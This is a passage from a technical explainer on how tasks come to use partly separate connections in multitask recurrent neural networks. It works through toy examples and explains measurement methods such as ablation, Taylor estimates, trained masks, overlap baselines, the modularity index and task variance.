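# Emergent modularity in recurrent networks: how learned tasks come to use partly separate connections

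## What does it mean for tasks in one recurrent network to use separate connections?

A recurrent neural network is an artificial neural network whose units feed back into one another, so its state at one moment depends partly on its state a moment before. Engineers use these networks for problems that unfold in time, and neuroscientists use small ones to model brain circuits that remember, decide and respond. One network can learn many tasks using a single set of connections, each of which is a weight from one unit to another, but a given task need not depend on every connection. Emergent modularity occurs when training, rather than a designer, makes different tasks depend on partly different parts of the network.

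### One update rule for every task

In the simple form that Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Growing Brains*, use, a recurrent network obeys two equations:

$$h_{t+1} = \phi(W h_t + W_{\text{in}} u_t + b^h), \qquad o_{t+1} = W_{\text{out}} h_{t+1} + b^o$$

Here $h_t$ is the list of unit activities at time step $t$, and $u_t$ is the input at that step. The matrix $W$ holds the recurrent connections, and its entry $W_{ij}$ is the weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$. $W_{\text{in}}$ holds the weights from the input to the units, $W_{\text{out}}$ holds the weights from the units to the output $o$, and the two $b$ terms are constant offsets. The activation function $\phi$ acts on each unit separately. A common choice is the rectified linear function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Another is the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which maps every number to a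 value between −1 and 1.

To train one network on several tasks, the experimenter adds a task cue to the input, usually a row of zeros with a single 1 in the position of the current task. On each trial, the network receives the cue and some stimuli and produces an output. The training algorithm compares this output with the correct response and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. The next trial may come from another task, but the algorithm adjusts the same weights. Liu and colleagues trained a network of 400 units on 20 tasks this way, with 160,000 possible recurrent connections. Its input had 32 numbers for stimuli, 20 for the cue, and one for a fixation signal that means "do not respond yet".

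A little algebra shows how much the cue can do. With a single 1 in the cue, its contribution to $W_{\text{in}} u_t$ is one fixed column of $W_{\text{in}}$; call it $c_k$ for task $k$. Writing $s_t$ for the rest of the input and $W_s$ for its weights,

$$h_{t+1} = \phi(W h_t + W_s s_t + b^h + c_k)$$

$W$ is identical in every task. The cue only adds a constant to each unit's input, so it cannot switch a connection off directly, but it can silence a unit. A silent unit transmits nothing through its outgoing connections, and if the cue holds its input far below zero, its incoming connections have no effect either. This is easy to arrange with the rectified function. A tanh unit outputs exactly zero only when its inputs happen to cancel, though a strong cue can still push it to one of its flat extremes, where changes in input barely affect its output.

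The 20 tasks come from a collection published in 2019 that much of this research reuses. They imitate laboratory experiments on animals. In Go, a stimulus appears at some angle on a circle, and the network must respond at that angle when the fixation signal turns off. Anti is the same except that the network must respond at the opposite angle. In Delay Go, the stimulus disappears before the response is due, so the network has to carry the angle in $h_t$ during the wait. In other tasks, the network must judge which of two stimuli is stronger, or whether two stimuli shown one after the other match.

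Liu and colleagues note that a network can solve all 20 tasks in this set when its only recurrent connections run from each unit back to itself. The tasks therefore don't require connections between different units, and some researchers prefer an extended set of 84 tasks that does.

### A network of four units

A network of four units can illustrate what "using the same connections" means. The units use the rectified function, and every recurrent weight is 1 or 0. Unit 1 receives a stimulus whose strength lies between 0 and 1. Task A is to report any stimulus, and Task B is to report only a stimulus stronger than 0.5. At least three wirings of this network can perform both tasks.

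| Wiring | Task A depends on | Task B depends on | Shared connections | Shared units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shared | 1→2, 2→4 | 1→2, 2→4 | both | 1, 2, 4 |
| Some shared | 1→2, 2→3 | 1→2, 2→4 | 1→2 | 1, 2 |
| None shared | 1→2, 2→4 | 1→3, 3→4 | none | 1, 4 |

In the first wiring the cue for task B subtracts 0.5 from unit 2, and that is the entire difference between the tasks. A stimulus of 0.3 reaches the output as 0.3 in task A and as nothing in task B; a stimulus of 0.9 arrives as 0.9 and as 0.4. In the second wiring the path forks after unit 2, and the cue silences whichever branch the current task does not need. In the third the fork comes earlier. During task A the cue holds unit 3 at zero, so cutting the connection 1→3 would make no difference to task A at all, although it would ruin task B. (In these last two wirings the cue for task B also subtracts the 0.5, from a unit on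 B's own branch.)

All three networks give the same outputs for the same inputs, so telling them apart requires an intervention, such as removing a connection and measuring which task's performance drops. In real networks, removing a connection usually lowers performance on a task slightly, rather than destroying it or leaving it unchanged, so any count of the connections a task "uses" needs a stated threshold for how large the drop must be.

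### Distinctions that are easy to blur

The third wiring separates the tasks by connection but not by unit. Removing unit 1 makes both tasks fail, so someone who looked only at units would see heavy sharing and miss that the tasks have no recurrent connection in common. Two tasks that share no units, however, also share no recurrent connections, since each connection needs a unit at both ends. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, silenced connections one at a time to see which of five arithmetic rules each one mattered for. Their networks were feedforward, meaning that signals run from input to output without loops. A connection could matter for any combination of the rules, which allows 31 patterns, so "separate" and "shared" are crude labels. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular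 than single neurons suggest*, add a further level, at which tasks use different patterns of activity across the same units.

A network is structurally modular if some groups of units have denser or stronger connections within the group than to units outside it. It is functionally modular if some parts matter for certain tasks and not for others. The third wiring has only functional modularity, since each of its four connections serves exactly one task, but together they form a diamond with no denser cluster.

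The gap opens in the other direction too. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built networks out of two recurrent modules of 25 units each and gave each module its own handwritten digit to look at. The correct answer depended on whether the two digits were both odd or both even, so in principle the modules needed to exchange only one bit. The experimenters controlled the fraction $p$ of possible cross-connections that existed. For this layout the modularity index $Q$, which scores how far connections inside groups exceed what chance would give, works out as

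$$Q = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

so it runs from 0 for fully mixed wiring up to 0.5 for complete isolation. Even above $Q = 0.4$, which by this formula means fewer than about one in nine possible cross-connections, the modules specialised only weakly in their own digits. Specialisation rose sharply only close to the maximum. This is one toy problem, but it is enough to rule out reading function straight off a wiring diagram.

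Liu and colleagues tested whether units with similar functions sat near one another. They laid the units out on a grid and grouped them by how strongly each took part in each task. Under ordinary training, the groups were as scattered as in random reshufflings. The same was true under a plain sparsity penalty, a training term that drives many weights to zero. Neighbouring units came to share a function only when the penalty also increased with the distance between connected units and the algorithm could swap units around. The scatter is unsurprising, since a unit's location has no effect in an ordinary network. The grid test would also miss a group of strongly coupled units that happened to lie far apart.

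Separation between tasks can be designed or learned. *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (2026) compares a single network with a designed alternative that sends the stimuli of task A to one recurrent module and those of task B to another, with no recurrent connections between the two. Because the separation is built in, this comparison can show what separation is good for, but it is not evidence that training would produce it. In the general scheme in Salatiello's *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), designed systems typically contain an explicit routing function that picks the active modules. An ordinary recurrent network has no such component, so if its cue ends up routing activity to different places, the network learned that arrangement in training. Some methods fall in between. *Sparse Competition during Training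 For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) describes a training objective that deliberately encourages modules by making groups of neurons compete for inputs, but does not specify which group should do what.

Modules may also correspond to sub-computations that several tasks share, rather than to whole tasks. With one module per task, a network trained on Go, Anti and their delayed versions would have four modules, and the two for the delayed tasks would each have to learn separately how to hold an angle in memory. The network could instead have one part that remembers the angle, one that reverses it and one that produces the response, with each task using the parts it needs. Liu and colleagues regard this arrangement as the optimal solution for the 20-task set, whose tasks were built from a common pool of such sub-computations. A network organised this way would look poorly separated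 to anyone expecting one module per task, because removing the memory part would damage both delayed tasks. Overlap between two tasks can therefore mean either that the network is poorly organised or that it uses the same module for a step the tasks have in common.

### Why sharing can be costly

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an earlier task because training on a later one overwrites the weights it needed. Suppose a network has learned task A and then trains only on task B. Each step changes a weight $w$ by an amount proportional to $-\partial L_B / \partial w$, where $L_B$ is the error on task B. This change doesn't take the error on task A into account, so it can make performance on task A worse. In the all-shared wiring above, training on task B might weaken the connection 1→2 so that the network ignores faint stimuli, and the network would then report them too weakly on task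 A. In the wiring with no shared connections, the cue silences unit 2 throughout training on B, so the gradient for 1→2 is zero and the connection doesn't change. This protection is weaker when the tasks are only partly separated, and it covers only the recurrent connections. Both tasks still get their answer from unit 4, and training on B can change that output weight. The designed two-module network has the same problem, since both of its modules feed one output layer. Mixing trials of all the tasks together avoids the problem, because the errors on every task then affect the weight changes, but it requires having all the tasks available from the beginning.

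### Why anyone expected modules to emerge

The expectation predates multitask recurrent networks and comes from simulated evolution, in which a computer keeps the better-performing candidates, copies them with random mutations and repeats. Evolving towards a fixed goal tended to produce tangled solutions. In 2005 Kashtan and Alon proposed that the fixed goal was the problem. When they repeatedly switched the goal between problems that combined the same sub-problems in different ways, modular networks evolved. On their account, the switching guides the population to a region of possible networks where good solutions to each goal lie close together, and that region seems to consist of modular networks. Evolution could also be much faster under these switching goals than under a constant one. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues,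 2009) later gave a mathematical model of this result.

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, found that modularity could evolve without a changing goal. They evolved feedforward networks to detect whether both the left and right halves of an eight-pixel "retina" contained an object. One set of populations was selected for performance alone, and another was also selected under a penalty on connections. After 25,000 generations with a constant goal, the networks evolved with the penalty had a median $Q$ of 0.42, against 0.18 for the others. The best split of the network put the left and right inputs in different modules in 56 per cent of runs with the penalty and in none without it. Networks could solve the task perfectly whether or not they were modular, so selection for performance alone did not favour modularity, but the good solutions with the lowest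 connection penalty were modular.

The same experiment is an early source for the idea that modular networks adapt faster. Clune and colleagues took networks that had reached perfect performance and changed the question from "both sides?" to "either side?". Networks evolved with a connection cost needed a median of 3 generations to adapt, while those evolved without it needed 65. In the reverse direction the figures were 12 and 222.5. These differences are large, but they can't be attributed to modularity alone, because the cost still applied after the switch and the networks evolved with it also had fewer connections to adjust. The cost also raised $Q$ somewhat on a problem with no separable halves, so a high $Q$ by itself is not evidence of a useful division of labour.

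These results may not carry over to trained recurrent networks. Evolution by mutation searches differently from gradient descent, and the retina networks answered one question at a time, with no cue and no need to keep the old answer available. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* describes a closer parallel in genetics, where one genotype must acquire new patterns of gene activity while preserving its old ones, and modules arise because they keep the patterns from interfering with each other. Salatiello suggests that the changing-goals result may explain why training on many tasks promotes modularity in recurrent networks. This is a plausible guess, but it needs its own experiments.

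### The two claims

Researchers who want modular networks usually promise two benefits, one of which is faster learning of new tasks. A network whose tasks use partly separate connections should need fewer trials, either because it can reuse an existing part or because new training disrupts less of what the network has already learned. Reuse requires parts that several tasks share, whereas protecting earlier learning requires parts that they do not share. A fair test has to compare networks with the same size, number of connections and previous training, which the retina experiment did not do.

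The other promised benefit is easier interpretation. If each part of a network has a limited job, a researcher should be able to examine that part alone, say what it computes, and predict which tasks will fail without it. Saying what a part computes requires more than knowing which connections each task depends on. In the four-unit network, knowing that task B depends on 1→3 and 3→4 shows where the computation happens, but a researcher must also notice that the cue subtracts 0.5 to learn that the task is about strong stimuli.

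## How can you measure which connections a task uses?

The recurrent networks in *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (2026) each have 512 units and 261,632 recurrent connections, not counting self-connections, which is too many to trace by eye. The practical way to find out which connections a task depends on is to interfere with them and measure the result. Researchers can remove connections one at a time, estimate the effect of each removal from a derivative, or search for a small set of connections that can do the task alone. The same network can look well separated under one method and thoroughly shared under another.

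### Removing one connection

Removing a part of a network to see which tasks get worse is called ablation. Shi and colleagues set one weight to zero, leave all the others as they are, and run the network on many inputs. The connection's score for task $A$ is the average squared change in the output:

$$S_{A,q} = \mathbb{E}_x \left\| f_A(x) - f_A^{(-q)}(x) \right\|^2$$

Here $f_A(x)$ is the network's output on task $A$ for input $x$, and $f_A^{(-q)}(x)$ is the output without connection $q$. The experimenter restores each connection before removing the next. Shi and colleagues applied this to feedforward networks, but the formula also works for a recurrent network if $f_A(x)$ is the output over the whole trial. The connection is then missing at every time step, so removing it can change the network's state early in the trial and affect its output much later.

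Raw scores are not comparable between tasks. In the all-shared wiring from the four-unit example, both tasks run through 1→2 and 2→4, so removing 1→2 makes the output always zero and both tasks fail completely. But if every stimulus strength between 0 and 1 is equally likely, 1→2 scores 1/3 for task A and only 1/24 for task B, because the intact network's outputs are smaller on task B. Shi and colleagues correct for this by dividing each score by the average squared output on that task, which gives 1→2 a score of 1 for both.

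Removing a connection can also change an output without causing a mistake. The networks in this study produce binary answers, and any output above 0.5 counts as a 1. If removing a connection lowers an output from 0.9 to 0.7, the connection's score goes up but the answer stays right. Measuring the drop in accuracy instead would avoid this, but most single removals in a large network change no answers, so nearly every connection would score zero.

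The other drawback is cost. Testing 261,632 connections on 20 tasks takes about 5.2 million evaluations, each over many trials.

### Estimating the effect from a derivative

A cheaper method uses the derivative of the output with respect to each weight, which training algorithms compute anyway. Removing a connection changes its weight from $\theta_q$ to zero. If the output responded to the weight along a straight line, the change in output would be $-\theta_q \, \partial f_A / \partial \theta_q$. Squaring this and averaging over inputs gives the first-order Taylor estimate of the ablation score:

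$$S^{\text{Taylor}}_{A,q} = \theta_q^2 \; \mathbb{E}_x \left\| \frac{\partial f_A(x)}{\partial \theta_q} \right\|^2$$

One backward pass gives the derivative of a single number with respect to every weight, but a network usually has many outputs. Shi and colleagues therefore multiply each output by a random +1 or −1, add the results and differentiate the total. When they square this derivative, the products between different outputs average to zero over the random signs, leaving the sum of the squared derivatives of the individual outputs. They used four sets of random signs. The number of passes no longer depends on the number of connections.

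This estimate relies on the straight-line assumption, which can be badly wrong in recurrent networks. Suppose a unit stores a positive number $h$ through a self-connection of weight $w = 1$. After 20 time steps the unit holds $w^{20}h = h$. Cutting the connection erases the number, so the true change is $h$. But the derivative of $w^{20}h$ at $w=1$ is $20h$, so the estimated change is 20 times too large and the score, which is squared, is 400 times too large. A longer delay increases the error. Rankings based on this estimate could therefore exaggerate the importance of memory connections for tasks with delays.

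The Taylor estimate can also be zero for an important connection. For example, a rectified unit that receives 0.5 from a stimulus and −1 through an inhibitory connection has a total input of −0.5, so it is silent. A tiny change to the inhibitory weight leaves the unit silent, so the derivative is zero, but removing the weight lets the unit respond at 0.5. Such connections may help keep two tasks separate by silencing units during the wrong task.

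In Shi and colleagues' feedforward networks, ablation and the Taylor estimate both identified sets of weights that preserved the intended task better than the other tasks. This supports using the estimate in feedforward networks but doesn't show that it is reliable in recurrent ones, so a sensible precaution is to ablate a random sample of connections and compare their true scores with the estimates.

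### Training a mask on frozen weights

Scores for single connections do not show which connections are enough to perform a task together. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, search for such a set directly. They train a mask, a list of which connections to keep and which to set to zero, and they never change the weights themselves. The procedure works on recurrent and feedforward networks alike:

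1. Train the network on all the tasks, then freeze its weights.
2. Give each weight $w_i$ an adjustable number $l_i$. The probability of keeping the weight is $\sigma(l_i) = 1/(1+e^{-l_i})$, which starts at 0.9 for every weight.
3. Draw "keep" or "remove" at random for each weight, and run the resulting network on examples of one task only.
4. Adjust the numbers $l_i$ to reduce the error on that task plus a penalty, $\alpha \sum_i l_i$. Repeat from step 3 many times.
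5. At the end, keep every weight whose probability is above 0.5.

The penalty pushes every $l_i$ down with the same strength $\alpha$, so a weight stays in the mask only if removing it would raise the error enough to outweigh the penalty. Repeating the procedure from step 2 with examples of another task gives that task's mask.

A random yes-or-no choice has no useful derivative, so step 4 needs a trick. Csordás and colleagues first draw a smooth number,

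$$s_i = \sigma\!\left( l_i - \log \frac{\log U_1}{\log U_2} \right)$$

where $U_1$ and $U_2$ are random numbers between 0 and 1. They keep the weight if $s_i$ exceeds 0.5, which happens with probability exactly $\sigma(l_i)$. When the algorithm computes derivatives, it treats the yes-or-no choice as if it had been $s_i$. The choice itself has to be all or nothing, because a mask with values such as 0.3 or 2 would rescale the weights, and the result could be a different computation from the one the network had learned.

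The size of $\alpha$ largely determines how many connections survive. If $\alpha$ is too low, the mask keeps connections the task doesn't need, so two tasks seem to share more connections than they do. Setting it too high removes connections the task needs. Csordás and colleagues train a mask on the full set of tasks, raise $\alpha$ until performance starts to fall, and then lower it until performance returns to an adequate level, such as 95 per cent of the original.

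They then test each mask. If the mask for task A isolates connections specific to A, the masked network should do well on A and badly on B. They also invert the mask, removing the connections it kept. If B uses entirely different connections, the network should still be able to perform B but not A. Inverting the mask also removes any connections that A and B share, so this test works only for tasks with disjoint connections.

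A serious objection to the whole approach is that a mask might create a way of doing task A instead of revealing the one the network already had. Zhou and colleagues showed in 2019 that masks can get useful performance out of a network with random, untrained weights, so choosing which weights to keep is evidently a form of learning. Csordás and colleagues checked for this problem by masking roughly half the layers of a trained network and leaving the rest whole. If masking had changed the computation, the masked layers should no longer have worked with the unmasked ones. Performance fell only a little in almost every case. The exception was a very large feedforward network with its early layers masked, perhaps because it had learned several routes to the same answer and the mask had removed part of some of them.

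They also checked that the method detects sharing when it exists. They took a feedforward network that added two separate pairs of numbers and copied the input and output weights for one pair to the other, which forced both additions through the same hidden layers. The masks then overlapped almost perfectly in those layers.

### From sets of connections to a usage ratio

Any of these tests, with a cut-off, gives a set of connections for each task. The term "usage ratio" has no fixed meaning in this literature, and the definition below is a working one, not a standard. If $C_A$ is the set of connections that pass a stated test for task $A$, and the network has $N$ connections in all, then

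$$\text{usage ratio of } A = \frac{|C_A|}{N}, \qquad \text{overlap ratio of } A \text{ with } B = \frac{|C_A \cap C_B|}{|C_A|}$$

where the bars count connections and $C_A \cap C_B$ contains those that both tasks use. The nearest published relative of the usage ratio is Shi and colleagues' retained-weight ratio, which divides the number of selected weights by the number of weights in the matrices they analysed, output weights included.

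The overlap ratio depends on which task's connections you divide by. If A uses 1,000 connections and B uses those same 1,000 plus 3,000 others, the overlap of A with B is 1 and the overlap of B with A is 0.25. Csordás and colleagues use two symmetrical measures instead. Intersection over union divides the number of shared connections by the number that either task uses, which gives 0.25 here. Intersection over minimum divides by the size of the smaller set, which gives 1.

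Even unrelated tasks will share some connections. If each task's connections were drawn at random from the whole network, each of A's connections would have a probability of $|C_B|/N$ of also belonging to B, so the chance overlap of A with B is the usage ratio of B.

Suppose a network has 10,000 connections and two tasks use 2,000 each. Both usage ratios are 0.2, so the chance overlap is also 0.2. During training, the number of connections the tasks share falls from 1,200 to 500.

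| | Shared connections | Overlap ratio | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 1,200 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Late in training | 500 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Expected by chance | 400 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

The tasks clearly share fewer connections than before, but still 100 more than chance predicts. In random draws of this size, the number shared would have a standard deviation of about 16, so the excess is too large to be luck. An overlap below 0.2 would be evidence that training actively pushes the tasks onto separate connections. The chance level also depends on how many connections each task uses. If each task came to need only 1,000, chance overlap would fall to 0.1 even if nothing had pushed the tasks onto separate connections.

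This baseline assumes that every task could use every connection, which is often false. Some units may be silent in all tasks, so their connections can't matter. If only 5,000 of the 10,000 connections ever carry a signal, the chance overlap is 2,000/5,000, or 0.4. The late value of 0.25 is then well below chance, and the same data support the opposite conclusion. A study should draw its random sets only from connections that matter for at least one task, or report both baselines.

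### What a cut-off can hide

The cut-off can determine the measured share of connections a task uses, regardless of what the network has learned. Shi and colleagues rank the weights in each matrix by their score for a given task and select the top quarter. A task that needs 5 per cent of the connections and a task that needs 60 per cent therefore both get a usage ratio of about 0.25, as would a task in an untrained network. Their rule also discards weights whose scores are practically zero, so the ratio can fall below a quarter when most weights do nothing, but it can't rise above a quarter except through ties. In their networks trained without a sparsity penalty, the ratio was close to a quarter, which they attribute mainly to the rule.

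Selecting a fixed quarter of the connections for each task also distorts the measured overlap between tasks. In a network of 10,000 connections, the task that needs 500 would be assigned 2,500. The extra 2,000 are included only because they come next in the ranking, so we can learn little about either task from whether they overlap with another task's connections.

Ranking is still useful for comparing which connections matter most. To measure how many a task needs, the experimenter has to let the number vary, for example by adding connections in order of importance until the network reaches 95 per cent of its normal performance on the task. Even then, the result depends on how clearly the importance scores separate. If they form one high group and one group near zero, every cut-off between the two selects the same connections. The usage ratio mostly reflects the choice of cut-off when the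 scores decline smoothly, so a plot of overlap against the cut-off is then more informative than any single value.

### Scoring how far importance is concentrated

Sorting connections into used and unused throws away a lot of detail. A connection that matters nine times as much for one task as for another counts as fully shared if both scores pass the cut-off. Shi and colleagues' score $M$ keeps the proportions. For connection $q$, let $V_{r,q}$ be its normalised importance for task $r$, set to zero if the connection missed that task's cut-off. Let $a_q$ be the total of these values over all $R$ tasks, and let $p_{r,q} = V_{r,q}/a_q$ be the share that belongs to task $r$. Then

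$$z_q = \frac{\sum_r p_{r,q}^2 - 1/R}{1 - 1/R}, \qquad M = \frac{\sum_q a_q z_q}{\sum_q a_q}$$

For each connection, the sum of squared shares is 1 when one task has all the importance and $1/R$ when all $R$ tasks have equal shares. Subtracting $1/R$ and dividing by $1 - 1/R$ rescales this sum to run from 0 to 1. $M$ is the average of the rescaled values over connections, with more weight given to important connections.

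With two tasks and a split of 0.9 to 0.1, the squared shares add up to $0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82$, so

$$z_q = \frac{0.82 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.64$$

If the connection's importance for the minor task had fallen just below that task's cut-off, the split would have become 1 to 0 and the score would have jumped to 1. So $M$ still depends on the cut-off, and a strict cut-off raises it.

$M$ is also lower when tasks share a module than when each task has its own copy. Suppose a network has five tasks, two of which require a memory and rely equally on the same memory connections. The squared shares for those connections sum to $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$, which gives a score of $(0.5-0.2)/0.8 = 0.375$. If the network had instead learned a separate copy of the memory for each of the two tasks, the connections in both copies would score 1.

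### Measuring the wiring alone

The modularity index $Q$ requires no tasks at all, only the recurrent weights. Wu and Gu (2024), in *Emergence of Modular Structure in the Recurrent Neural Network*, apply the version for directed networks that Leicht and Newman proposed in *Community structure in directed networks* (2007):

$$Q = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i,j} \left[ A_{ij} - \frac{k_i^{\text{in}} \, k_j^{\text{out}}}{m} \right] \delta(c_i, c_j)$$

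$A_{ij}$ is the absolute value of the weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$, and $m$ is the total of these values. $k_i^{\text{in}}$ is the total strength arriving at unit $i$, and $k_j^{\text{out}}$ is the total leaving unit $j$. $\delta(c_i,c_j)$ is 1 if the two units belong to the same group and 0 otherwise, so only pairs within a group count. The fraction in the brackets is the strength expected between the two units in a random network. *A Survey of Community Detection from an Operations Research Perspective* (2026) explains that every unit in this random network keeps its incoming and outgoing totals. Without the fraction, two units that connect strongly to everything would look like a module for that reason alone.

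Consider four units in two isolated pairs. Units 1 and 2 connect to each other in both directions with weight 1, and so do units 3 and 4. The total $m$ is 4, and every unit has one incoming and one outgoing connection, so the expected strength between any two units is 1/4. Each pair contains two actual connections and, counting each unit with itself, four ordered combinations with an expected total of $4 \times 1/4 = 1$. The excess is 1 per pair, and

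$$Q = \frac{1 + 1}{4} = 0.5$$

The maximum modularity for $k$ groups is $1 - 1/k$, reached when the groups are equal and fully isolated. A value of 0.5 therefore means complete isolation in a network with two groups, but not in one with four, where the maximum is 0.75.

This calculation does not take tasks into account. $Q$ is 0.5 whether task A uses the first pair and task B the second, so that they share no connections, or both tasks use only the first pair and share all their connections. For the diamond-shaped wiring, $Q$ is misleading in the opposite direction, because the tasks are fully separate but the best grouping of the four units scores only 0.125. That grouping puts units 1 and 2 together and units 3 and 4 together, which splits each task's path between the two groups.

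Taking absolute values also means that inhibition between two groups counts as coupling and lowers $Q$, even though strong inhibition may stop one group from interfering with the other's task. Researchers usually choose the groups with an algorithm that searches for the grouping with the highest $Q$. Because this search can find a grouping that scores above average even in random wiring, a positive $Q$ means little until the researcher compares it with the result of the same search on shuffled weights.

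In *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025) computed a non-directed $Q$ twice for the same recurrent networks, once from the weights and once from the correlations between units' activities. The networks had to separate two mixed signals, and a training penalty discouraged the two halves of each network from carrying the same information. Without a penalty on weight size, $Q$ averaged 0.38 for activity and 0.013 for the weights, so the units clearly worked in two groups, but this grouping was barely detectable in the weights.

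Their other experiment is harder to interpret. Smaller networks had to remember two independent bits, and the wiring score stayed below 0.1 in 10 of 20 runs. Tomoda and colleagues say that in these runs the halves specialised without forming wiring modules. But in the example they show in detail, one half had lost most of its connections and the other half handled both bits. The penalty was still low because a half that produces mostly noise shares little information with anything. At least in that run, the low wiring score was accurate, because the two halves did not divide the work.

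### Watching units instead of removing connections

Task variance is the oldest and cheapest measure in research on the 20-task set. The experimenter runs the network through all the conditions of one task, such as every stimulus angle, and computes how much each unit's activity varies between them. A unit whose activity depends on the condition is presumably doing something for that task. To compare two tasks, researchers use the fractional task variance,

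$$\text{FTV}_i(A,B) = \frac{\text{TV}_i(A) - \text{TV}_i(B)}{\text{TV}_i(A) + \text{TV}_i(B)}$$

where $\text{TV}_i(A)$ is the task variance of unit $i$ in task $A$. It runs from −1, for a unit that varies only in task B, to +1, for one that varies only in task A. No removal is necessary, and the results for all tasks together give each unit a profile, which makes it easy to find groups of units that take part in the same tasks. The method can also be applied to recordings from a brain, where nobody can delete connections one by one.

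A unit's profile does not show which of its connections each task uses. The unit's activity may vary during a task without affecting the output, because it may only reflect activity elsewhere in the network. A unit with zero task variance may still be essential. For example, it might fire at a constant rate throughout task A and so keep a disruptive group of units silent.

Fractional task variance can make a shared unit look specialised, as it does in the all-shared wiring. Both tasks fail completely without unit 2. In task A, the unit's activity equals the stimulus and has a variance of 16/192 when the stimuli are evenly spread. In task B, the cue subtracts 0.5, so the activity is zero half the time and the variance is 5/192. The fractional task variance is therefore $(16-5)/(16+5)$, or about 0.52. Saha and colleagues count a unit as specialised when this value is above 0.5 or below −0.5,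 so they would classify unit 2 as specialised for task A.

The activation function also has a large effect on how many units count as specialised. Saha and colleagues trained networks of 256 units on 11 of the 20 tasks, some with tanh units and some with softplus units, a smoothed version of rectified units. Both types exceeded 95 per cent accuracy on every task. For one pair of tasks, Anti and a decision task, 74 per cent of the softplus units counted as specialised, but only 30 per cent of the tanh units did. A cue cannot easily silence a tanh unit, so the tanh networks may share more between tasks, or they may keep the tasks apart in a way that isn't visible in single units. Task variance alone cannot distinguish these possibilities.

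### Redundant pathways and interactions

Trained networks often have more than one way to produce an answer, so a task may not have one definite set of connections. Suppose two parallel connections carry the same signal, and either is enough to drive the output. Removing one changes nothing, so ablating connections one at a time gives both a score of zero, even though the task fails when both are removed. With a trained mask, the penalty pushes the mask to keep only one of the two, and chance determines which. The masks for tasks A and B might therefore keep different connections and show zero overlap, even though both tasks use the same pair.

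Csordás and colleagues found evidence of this kind of redundancy in the networks that add two pairs of numbers. They trained a mask for each addition, then removed every hidden-layer connection that one of the masks had kept, leaving the input and output layers intact. The networks still scored around 90 per cent on both additions, so the hidden layers apparently contained several subnetworks that could each perform the addition.

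The amount of redundancy may also depend on how many tasks a network learns. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) trained small non-recurrent networks on between one and six logic operations and counted how many different explanations fitted each trained network. The number fell as operations were added, up to four. If recurrent networks behave the same way, comparing networks trained on few tasks with networks trained on many will mix real differences in sharing with differences in redundancy. Network size poses a similar problem. Csordás and colleagues found that the measured sharing changed as they enlarged a network, even when a much smaller one could already solve the task.

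A connection's importance can also depend on other connections. For example, if two connections carry the same signal to a unit with weights of +1 and −1, they cancel. Removing both has no effect, but removing only one disturbs the output, so single ablation ranks both as important for a task that needs neither. Across hundreds of thousands of connections, such interactions mean that the scores cannot simply be added up. Shi and colleagues therefore test each selected set as a whole, by silencing all other connections and measuring what the network can still do. In their networks trained without a sparsity penalty, keeping only the top quarter of weights for a rule did not fully preserve performance on that rule, so some connections that seemed unimportant individually were evidently important together.

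For trained masks, you can find out how much of this affects a result by training two masks for the same task from different random draws and measuring their overlap. Csordás and colleagues did this for 100 pairs of image classes in convolutional networks, which are not recurrent. The average intersection over union was 93 per cent, equivalent to an overlap ratio of about 0.96 for sets of equal size. This same-task overlap is the ceiling for judging the overlap between different tasks, and chance overlap is the floor. If two masks for task A in a network shared only 0.65 of their connections, an overlap of 0.6 between tasks A and B would mean that the tasks were hardly separated.

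## Do tasks separate when a network is simply trained on many of them?

Tasks often separate, at least at the level of units. In 2019, the researchers who introduced the 20-task set tested whether a network that learns many tasks gives each one its own group of units, spreads every task over all of its units, or does something in between. Groups of specialised units appeared even though nothing in the training rewarded separation, and most later work starts from that result. It is less clear whether the connections between units also separate, because there is less evidence on connections and the most direct evidence comes from a different kind of task.

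### Clusters of units in the 2019 networks

The standard network in the 2019 study had 256 recurrent units with the softplus activation function, which never falls below zero and has no upper limit. Stimuli arrived on two rings of input units, or "modalities", which could stand for, say, the colour and motion of an object. Training interleaved trials of all 20 tasks at random, with two tasks appearing five times as often as the rest. In these two, both modalities carry a pair of stimuli, and the task cue determines which modality the network should judge and which it should ignore. Without the extra practice, networks got stuck ignoring the cue and combining both modalities, which gives the right answer about 75 per cent of the time.

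After training, the researchers computed each unit's task variance in every task and clustered the units by the resulting profiles, which gave about 15 clusters in their example network. They then silenced one cluster at a time and retested the network on all 20 tasks. One cluster was specialised for the three Anti tasks, another for decisions about the first modality, and a third for decisions about the second. A fourth took part in decisions between two stimuli, both when they were simultaneous and when they were separated by a delay.

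In the 2019 result, the clusters mostly served families of tasks, and a single task could use several clusters, so there was not one module per task. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) overstates this result when it describes subsets of neurons "each engaged only during one particular task".

Pairs of tasks also differed in how many units they shared. Almost no units took part in both Anti and a simple decision task. Every unit that varied in the simple decision task also varied in its delayed version, but some units varied only in the delayed version. The two tasks that required ignoring a modality each had their own group of units and shared a third group.

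The researchers examined that last pair more closely. Silencing the private group for the first modality left the network unable to do the task that depends on it but left the other decision tasks intact. Silencing the common group disrupted all the decision tasks. When the researchers averaged the weights between units that preferred similar stimulus directions, they found that each private group excited itself and the common group and inhibited the other private group. The cue for each task had strongly negative weights to the other task's private group, which kept that group silent.

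### When the clusters fail to appear

The 2019 study repeated the training with 256 combinations of settings: four activation functions, two architectures, two ways of choosing the starting weights, and four strengths each, including zero, for a penalty on weights and a penalty on activity. Among the networks that learned every task, the number of clusters ranged from 2 to 30, the lowest and highest values the algorithm allowed.

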